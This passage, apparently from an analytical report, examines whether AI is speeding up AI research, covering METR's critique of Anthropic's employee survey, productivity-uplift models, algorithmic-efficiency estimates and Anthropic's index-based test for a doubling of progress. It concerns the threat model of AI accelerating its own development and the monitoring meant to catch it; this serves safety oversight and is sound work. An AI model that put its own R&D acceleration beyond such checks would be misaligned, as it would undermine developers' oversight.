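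In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected most strongly to the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the risk at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

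The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this framing and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about calibration, because its trials had led it to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work, let alone what a model they have barely used might do with better tools.

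Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk, although it saw no reason in the summaries it read to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

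METR sent Anthropic its draft criticisms in March, and the company proposed to correct this point. METR therefore published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. The correction would fix the count, but not the 50% option or the framing. In August, Anthropic issued another risk report that also covered automated research. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust that can request an outside review of that report had not requested one.

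### Working backwards from records

Computer records don't depend on memory, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In a February 2026 analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. METR compared these estimates with the time each person spent and found time savings of about 1.5× to 13×.

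These are savings on new tasks, so METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real uplift. One staff member checked eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them, or 47% of the estimated manual work, would not have existed without AI. The language model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. Overall uplift is lower still because nobody uses Claude Code all day. A researcher who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5. The person with the highest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between one and one and a half. Parallel agents may explain the difference, or that person may have given them more low-value work.

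Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day. His simplest model assumes that AI helps only with code:

uplift = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This formula makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. Kwa therefore varied that assumption, using the elasticity of substitution σ. A low σ means that code and other work are like left and right shoes, and a high one that they are like butter and margarine:

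| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how useful extra code is without more thinking, because two effects cancel out. If extra code is of little use, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously faster for them to have produced eight times as much code. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Time records would show which case applies.

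Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly for an increase of about 7.4×. They don't cancel as closely for the later figure of more than 45× in Anthropic's prospectus. Putting 45 into the same equations gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12.2 if σ is 2. The later figure is therefore much less informative about uplift than the older one, even if all the code was useful.

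Part of the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code probably comes from wordier code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the speedup falls to about 2. It rises to 3.2 in the simple model if AI makes all other research work 1.3 times as fast. He settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

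Kwa's weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He concedes that writing code with agents is fun and that people may do too much of it. His colleagues have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method to check one result. Work like this increases the amount of code written but may add almost nothing to the research.

### From more code to more releases

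Two field studies outside the frontier labs examined what happens to the extra code. One, by He and colleagues (July 2026), measured 2.09 times as many pull requests among 802 developers. That is close to Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, but the two figures measure different things. Becker and colleagues warn that developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) tracked developers' work through to the release of new software versions. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

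Releases may have grown less than coding activity because people still have to review and test changes, however quickly AI writes the code. Some of the activity may also be wordier code or features that nobody needed. If releases have become bigger, the 30% understates the gain. Still, a company that looked only at coding activity would have expected far more finished software than it got, and a lab that infers research output from code could overestimate it in the same way.

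### What range is left

No published trial has timed frontier-lab researchers using 2026 models, so any estimate for them has to combine evidence from other people and other models with the researchers' own opinions. Most of this evidence fits an uplift in value of roughly 1.5 to 3 in spring 2026 for research staff who used to spend about half their time coding. The lower end allows for wordy code, Cadillac tasks and the kind of overconfidence METR measured. The upper end requires AI to help with more than code. Anthropic's 4× is possible, but only if its staff judge their own productivity much better than the developers in METR's trial did. An uplift close to 1 would mean that nearly all of Anthropic's extra code was worthless for research, which is hard to believe because its staff aren't paid for writing more code.

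The range covers very different tasks. On coding work that people choose to give to agents, AI can cut the time needed by a factor of ten or more. On small changes to a large program that the developer knows well, early-2025 AI slowed the work down, and results from late 2025 are consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to a 1.6-fold speedup. Neither METR's trials nor the code counts measure how much AI helps people choose an experiment or interpret a surprising result. A researcher who spends most of the week on such work may have gained little, even in a lab where agents write nearly all the code.

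## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

A lab whose researchers produce twice as much with AI will probably not improve its models twice as fast, because some steps take as long as before, experiments need chips as well as people, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The progress multiplier is likely to be smaller than the productivity uplift, but how much smaller is disputed.

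### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law, the rule that capped the restaurant's gains from its robot, has a simple formula:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times. With infinitely fast AI, the overall speedup still could not exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5 times.

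| Share sped up | 2× faster | 4× faster | 10× faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula uses a share of time, so the labs' published shares of code or tasks can't go into it. For the invented team that wants its next model to make fewer calculation errors, one attempt might take 20 working days: two to decide what to try, eight to write the code and exercises, seven to train and test, and three to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the attempt takes 12.8 days, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Doubling the writing speed again would save less than half a day, while halving the time for training and testing would save three and a half days.

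After coding, the main bottlenecks are running experiments, reviewing work and choosing research directions. AI can help with all three, and Claude already reviews code at Anthropic. But chips limit how quickly a training run can finish, and the evidence that models choose good research directions is weak.

People who expect very fast progress accept this kind of limit too. The AI 2027 scenario assumed that AI able to do all research engineering would make AI research five times as fast, which in Amdahl's terms means a fifth of the original time is not sped up. One reader who considers the scenario aggressive but plausible expects research to become about three times as fast, which leaves a third. The reader was commenting on *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects essay that criticises the scenario.

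Amdahl's law describes one project whose steps can't overlap. In a lab, researchers can work on something else during a training run, so faster coding can let the lab run more projects even if each one still takes weeks. This works until the lab runs out of chips or of people to supervise the projects.

Researchers can also use more of what AI makes cheap to compensate for what stays scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this possibility. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and computing power for running it is unlimited, AI can multiply research output by at most:

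ceiling = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

As in Kwa's estimate, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. At σ = 0, every project needs tasks in fixed proportions, and the ceiling is the same as Amdahl's, which is five when AI can do 80% of the tasks. For that same 80%, the ceiling is 25 at σ = 0.5 and about 62 at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. That value comes from a model of AI automation in the wider economy, not from observing a lab. A lab would approach the ceiling only with enormous numbers of AI researchers. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would stop progress much earlier.

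### From uplift to progress

A simple way to include chips and diminishing returns is a constant-elasticity rule:

progress multiplier = uplift^e

At an elasticity *e* of 1, doubling researchers' output would double the pace, and at 0 it would change nothing.

Anthropic has made such an estimate but has not published the elasticity it used. It says the roughly fourfold uplift that its staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview less than doubles overall progress, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes chips. The uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger to double progress in this way.

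This calculation is an illustration, not Anthropic's own. Suppose progress scales as uplift to the power *e*. If an uplift of 40 doubles progress, then *e* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and an uplift of 4 makes progress only 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. "Roughly ten times" is imprecise, but the result doesn't change much if doubling progress requires an uplift of 20 (1.4 times as fast) or 80 (1.2 times as fast).

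The shape of the curve matters more. Amdahl's law can also give a doubling at an uplift of 40, if researchers' work makes up 51% of the time and the rest doesn't speed up at all. It then gives a larger gain at moderate uplifts:

| Productivity uplift | Progress multiplier, constant elasticity | Progress multiplier, Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
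| 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both columns fit what Anthropic published. For an uplift between 1.5 and 3, the range that best fits the evidence for spring 2026, they give a multiplier between about 1.1 and 1.5. But the table depends on one company's estimate, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company used this estimate to argue that the model had not reached it.

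### A speed-up that fades

Neither formula includes time. Tadepalli, like most economists who study the question, assumes that the growth rate of AI technology depends on research output and on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate = δ × (research output)^λ × (technology level)^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall scale. When λ is below 1, people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling research output less than doubles progress. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

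In this equation, a one-off increase in productivity doesn't raise the pace permanently. Suppose that AI suddenly doubles research output and then helps no further. Suppose also that research inputs otherwise triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, and that parallel work causes no duplication. Progress would run at twice its normal pace at first, 1.4 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because the lab would reach the harder problems sooner. If technology also normally triples each year, the lab would end up permanently about seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

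The uplift would have to keep growing for progress to stay at twice its old pace. If a survey finds the same uplift two years in a row, the pace may therefore have almost returned to normal. The multiplier also depends on when an analyst measures it, since the same AI help looks much more powerful in its first months than a year later.

### Can better researchers make up for scarce chips?

The size of *e* depends heavily on whether extra research labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes both sides. Sceptics of a rapid acceleration say researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments, so a lab with a million brilliant AI researchers and the same chips would soon have a long queue of experiments. Their opponents reply that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments, because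 they design each one more carefully and drop bad ideas before testing them.

The disagreement comes down to the value of σ between labour and chips. In the following invented example, labour and chips matter equally at first, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI multiplies the amount of labour:

| σ | Research effort with 4× labour | With 40× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
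| 2.58 | 2.3× | 15× | No limit |
| 1 | 2× | 6.3× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.95× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The rows differ by a factor of about two at four times the labour and by a factor of 15 at 40 times, so which row is correct matters much more for forecasts than for explaining progress so far. Anthropic's statement that a doubling needs an uplift of about 40 is close to the row for σ = 0.5, though other combinations of assumptions would also fit.

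Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and computing can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by buying far more computing per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives a σ of 2.58.

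But a fixed amount of computing buys fewer useful experiments as models grow. If a lab has ten times as many chips, but its newest model takes ten times as much computing to train, it can run no more experiments near that scale than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore built another model that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

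Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the results, but any change in it over the ten years would. They warn that assuming a constant fraction could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

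The historical data also can't show what happens when AI does the research, since Whitfill and Wu assume that it contributed nothing before 2025. In their experiment-counting model, if researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of the frontier model as from a full-size one, the same chips support a thousand times as many informative experiments. As long as that ratio stays fixed, it doesn't affect σ or the conditions for runaway progress. But if AI became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, and could halve the size of the necessary experiment, the lab would gain as much as from doubling its research chips.

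Current evidence on that skill is mixed. Models often improved on a researcher's next step when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. But the agents that wrote the two rejected conference papers abandoned promising ideas after tests that were too small, which saved computing but taught the agents less.

An Interconnects essay argues that AI is unlikely to get much better at this kind of judgment soon. It describes AI research as messy work in which people poke around in data, build intuitions and launch big training runs on a hunch. The team behind Tülu 3, a set of openly published models, found that a small set of artificial instruction data unexpectedly improved mathematics and reasoning. An agent optimising one narrow score would have had no reason to look there. The essay also argues that progress has followed the growth in computing too closely for AI research to accelerate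 itself.

The commenter replies that AI which beats people at the whole job would also be better at the messy parts, and could be much faster and cheaper. The commenter adds that chips for AI researchers need not be a pure expense, since more efficient algorithms would free up chips elsewhere. The two disagree partly because Interconnects describes systems that are good at coding and at raising a score, while the commenter describes systems that also have good research judgment. The models of 2026 are closer to the first kind, so today's multiplier is a poor guide to what the second kind would do.

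Using AI models as researchers also takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but the share can't keep growing at that rate for long without taking chips from experiments.

A lab could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or, more cheaply, varying the amount of AI labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, chips and labour would be complements.

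### How fast algorithms improve

Instead of estimating each step from uplift to progress, an analyst can measure what research produces. The most direct measure is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is 3× if a lab needs only a third of last year's computing power for the same score. Published estimates differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
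| Initial training, small models | 1.5× |
| Initial training, frontier-sized models | 2.5× |
| Initial training, one rate for all sizes | 3× |
| Running a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2× |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× |
| All stages of training, from combined benchmark scores | 6× |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× |

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Cunningham and colleagues collected it along with the 3.5× and 10× figures. The 3.2× figure is Tadepalli's main estimate and covers the computing needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can run. It is based on the prices of a few openly available models, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. Figures without such a correction are far higher. The Interconnects commenter, for example,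 says the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 40 a year.

The 6× figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used the capability scale behind the ECI. They first looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing, which shows how much capability rises from computing alone. They then took the best models of each year, subtracted the gain that their extra computing should have produced, and credited the rest to better algorithms. The results depend strongly on the family:

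| Model family | Capability gained when computing grows 2.7-fold | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50× |

If more computing power adds little capability, as in the LLaMA 3.1 family, better algorithms have to explain more of the progress, and matching their contribution would take a lot of computing power. Both effects raise the estimated efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The average across the three families gives a gain of 6×, with a range from 1× to 50×.

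Efficiency may also grow at different rates for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, whose work supplies the lowest two figures, found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some of the most important advances save much more computing at large scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimate that companies training the largest models have gained a factor of tens of thousands in efficiency, while small developers have gained little more from algorithms than from better hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for a similar effect and reported that it was negligible. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, no single yearly rate applies to the whole field, and each estimate depends on the size of the model and the older method used as the baseline.

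All of these methods count any progress that computing doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. That includes the effects of better training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress, and of errors in the figures for computing, which are especially uncertain for models released since 2024.

### How a doubling could go unnoticed

Efficiency gains multiply, so doubling the speed of research squares the yearly gain. If research makes training 3 times as efficient each year, doubling its speed would make training 9 times as efficient each year. The gap between the published estimates of 3× and 10× is therefore equivalent to slightly more than a doubling of research speed, even though the estimates cover overlapping periods. If an analyst used the 3× estimate for 2024 and the 10× estimate for 2026, the speed of research would appear to have doubled when only the estimation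 method had changed.

The uncertainty within one method can be just as large. The interval for LLaMA 3.1 runs from 7× to 50×, so its upper end is about seven times its lower end. That ratio is even larger for the other two families.

Applying the same method to successive years would help, because some of its errors would affect every year alike. An analyst could then detect a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress without knowing the true rate. But the analyst would still need to know how much computing went into each new model, which labs rarely publish. Suppose the best models gain 0.55 capability units in one year and 0.85 in the next. Using Ho and colleagues' average figures, the pace of algorithmic progress doubled if training computing grew 4.5-fold in both years. If training computing grew 4.5-fold in the first year and 26-fold in the second, algorithms improved no faster than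 before.

This gap in the data affects forecasts more than any other in Tadepalli's model. Knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### Higher scores from more chips

A benchmark score doesn't show how much of an improvement came from research. A lab that trains the same kind of model with more computing power gets a better model, even if its researchers have discovered nothing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010.

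There are two ways to estimate what this growth adds to the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues compared many models and found that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training computing grows 2.7-fold. At 4.5-fold growth a year, computing would add almost 10 points a year. The averages from the LLaMA families, converted to ECI points, give only about 4 points per 2.7-fold increase, or 6 points a year. The lower figure is probably closer to the effect of computing alone, because models trained with more computing also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms. An estimate based on many models can therefore include some of the gains from research. The LLaMA comparison avoids this problem, but it covers only 12 models.

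The ECI has recently risen by about 14 points a year. By these estimates, growth in computing accounts for 6 to 10 of those points, and research and data account for the other 4 to 8. If computing growth increased from 4.5-fold to 10-fold a year, the index would rise by 17 to 19 points a year even if research speed stayed the same. Someone looking only at the index could therefore wrongly attribute the effect of new data centres to AI researchers.

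Conversely, research could speed up substantially without the index rising any faster. If a chip shortage cut the growth of training compute to 2-fold a year, compute's contribution to the index would fall from 6 points a year to about 3. Research that ran 40% faster would make up the difference, and the index would keep rising by 14 points a year.

This division is less clear if some algorithms only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, with capability = min(A, T) × T, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 400. A lab in this position could improve its algorithms for a year and see no better scores until its next data centre opened. Gundlach and colleagues take their results to mean that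 a limit on computing could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation, in which researchers have favoured methods that work at large scale because they expected ever more chips. If they stopped getting more chips, they might look for other methods.

Even without these complications, a modest speed-up in research would barely change how fast the ECI rises. If AI made research 1.3 times as fast and computing grew as before, the index would rise by 15 to 16 points a year instead of 14. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score.

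## Detecting a speed-up in capability and tracing its cause

A small speed-up in research disappears in the margin of error, but a large one should be visible. Anthropic watches for a large one under its safety policy. A model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the rate of progress, or roughly two years of progress in one.

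The doubling has to come from AI. Anthropic is worried about a loop in which AI development speeds up AI development, and it wants its threshold to trigger early in that loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. A lab that hires twice as many people and buys twice as many chips may also progress faster, but that isn't the same loop.

### How the test works

Nobody can observe how fast a lab would have progressed without AI, so Anthropic first checks whether capability is rising faster than before. If it isn't, the company argues, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating progress. The company still has to find the cause of any speed-up it detects.

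Anthropic measures capability with the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's index. In April 2026, the AECI covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public data to the internal data, so the link is weak. Anthropic plots each of its models at the best setting and leaves out any model that doesn't beat the earlier ones.

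It then splits the record at a chosen model, called the breakpoint, fits one straight line to each part, and divides the slopes:

slope ratio = recent AECI points per year / earlier AECI points per year

A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. The result depends on where the record is split, so Anthropic tries three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before the newest.

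### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first published this test with Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, and these two breakpoints gave the extremes:

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace (points a year) | Recent pace (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Even the lowest ratio is close to a doubling. But the highest depends on the 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released the same model a month later, the same rise would have been spread over 91 days and the ratio would have been about 2.9.

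The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they provide little information about how far its capability exceeds them. Anthropic calculates its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on particular tests, but not whether the whole collection favours Anthropic's models, which the company may have tuned towards the tests it uses every day. Ramez Naam tried to convert the score to the public scale and found a less impressive jump, but his conversion may contain errors, since its value for the older Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one.

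Anthropic checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also repeated the calculation for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The bend held up under these checks, but Anthropic says the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

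The essay that estimated half a year's progress in two months also gave a more alarming interpretation. Its author read the scores off Anthropic's chart, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Using the steepest fitted line instead gives more than eight months of progress in two. According to the essay, if a threefold speed-up (roughly the middle of Anthropic's range) continued, METR's time horizon would double every month instead of every three, and by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but took the scenario seriously because neither outsiders nor Anthropic knew whether the new pace would last.

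### Why Anthropic doesn't credit AI

Anthropic accepts that its progress sped up, but gives four reasons for concluding that AI did not double it.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people behind the advances confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because the advances are commercially sensitive, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. METR had also seen some unpublished results from Anthropic's monitoring for research acceleration when it reviewed the February risk report.

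Interviews are a good way to find out who had an idea, but a worse way to find out when the resulting improvement would have arrived without AI. Suppose a researcher on the invented team thinks of the new training exercises in October. Agents write the code, so she tests the idea in November instead of January. She would truthfully call the idea her own, even though AI brought the improvement forward by two months.

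Anthropic's claim also covers only "the gains we can identify". The essay cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If that is right, part of the jump may have come from computing power. That would support Anthropic's view that AI was not the cause, but human research would then account for less of the jump.

Anthropic also points out that the test is retrospective. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show how Mythos Preview itself will affect research. This is true, but it isn't evidence against AI having caused the bend. If earlier, weaker models had already doubled the pace, Mythos Preview would be more likely to cross the threshold.

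Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold productivity uplift less than doubles the speed of progress is a stronger argument. Earlier models presumably helped less, so they are even less likely to have caused a doubling. If staff overestimated their uplift, as METR suspects, the argument is stronger still. But the calculation depends on how much extra productivity speeds up progress. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the speed of progress rises as a constant power of uplift, his figure implies that an uplift of 5.6, not far above fourfold, would be enough for a doubling, while Anthropic's estimate implies that it would take an uplift of roughly 40.

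Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, since it followed up positive claims and would have missed contributions that nobody noticed. A model that reliably carries out other people's plans may also speed up research by saving the team weeks, even if it deserves no credit for a discovery.

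Together, the interviews and the productivity estimate make it unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by April 2026. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. If AI made progress 1.3 times as fast and the true slope ratio was 1.86, other causes would need to explain only a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

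### A jump or a new slope

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above that line, which is within the margin of error, compared with 5.8 points above it for Mythos Preview.

At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. A single discovery could have added them all at once. But if Anthropic's pace had doubled in early November 2025, it would have gained an extra 13.6 points a year from then on, and by April that would also have come to 5.8. The score of Mythos Preview can't distinguish these two histories. Later models can, because after a jump the lead over the old line stays the same, while at a doubled pace it keeps growing:

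| Model | Release date | Lead after a jump | Lead at doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

Opus 4.7 gained little from whatever had improved Mythos Preview, which was already some evidence against a faster pace throughout the company. But Opus 4.7 came too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development. Opus 4.8 was also below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left the slope ratios unchanged.

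Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, so scores are comparable only within one system card:

| System card | Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | none given | 11 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | none given | 11 |
| | Mythos Preview | 158.3 | none given | 11 |
| Opus 5, July | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
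| | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 | 97 |
| | Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 | 64 |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 1.8 points lower in September than in July although the model hadn't changed, a drop equal to about seven weeks of progress at the old pace. Anyone who compared its July score with the September score of Mythos 5.1 would conclude that Anthropic had made almost no progress over the summer.

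Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not take this as a further acceleration. It also did not count Opus 5 as a new frontier model, because its score, though nominally the highest so far, was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Leaving it out probably didn't hide an acceleration. Opus 5 scored only 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5 after 45 days, a rate of about 6.5 points a year, so including it would probably have lowered the recent slope. Size is also a less satisfying explanation of the jump after Opus 5, because a model from the smaller tier had caught up with the larger one.

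By September, Anthropic was more definite, calling the Mythos Preview jump "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". Mythos 5.1 was above the old line by about as much as other recent Mythos models. The September scores support Anthropic's interpretation. They rose by 2.5 points in the 84 days from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The old pace would have added 3.1 points, and double that pace would have added 6.3.

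A general index could still miss faster progress in the skills that matter most for research. In pre-release testing, METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at the constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend increase in certain research skills, but thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments, where feedback is scarcer.

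### Signs inside the company

Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its own research, using productivity estimates, usage and output, but publishes little of this data. In July, it reported a meaningful speed-up, mostly in engineering rather than research judgment, that fell short of a sustained doubling. It added that it would have expected more staff to adopt Opus 5 if it were a big practical advance over Mythos 5. Adoption is only a rough guide, because people may keep using a familiar tool or not yet know what a new one can do.

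OpenAI's success rates come from a changing mix of tasks. CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal tests, avoids this by giving successive models the same real problems. Each model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and none of the three did. But finding faults is only part of research, and a model could greatly speed up the company without being able to replace anyone.

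In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It had also become less confident that the risk was low, partly because it saw early signs of a possible acceleration.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before can be reconciled with the September finding. The estimate partly reflects unreleased models, which don't appear on Anthropic's chart. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had a model more capable than Mythos 5 by August. METR's figure also covers the speed-up from all causes, while Anthropic denies only that AI doubled the pace. If AI made progress 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast, the range that best fitted the evidence for the spring, other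 causes would have to contribute a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 to produce a doubling. That is plausible, since Anthropic's staff had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024.

### How many models it takes

The September scores favour a jump, but they don't prove it. A rough calculation shows how long it would take to be sure. Suppose that Anthropic releases a new best model every two months, that each score has a 95% margin of error of 5 points either way, roughly as in September, and that the errors are independent. The margin of error on the slope is then:

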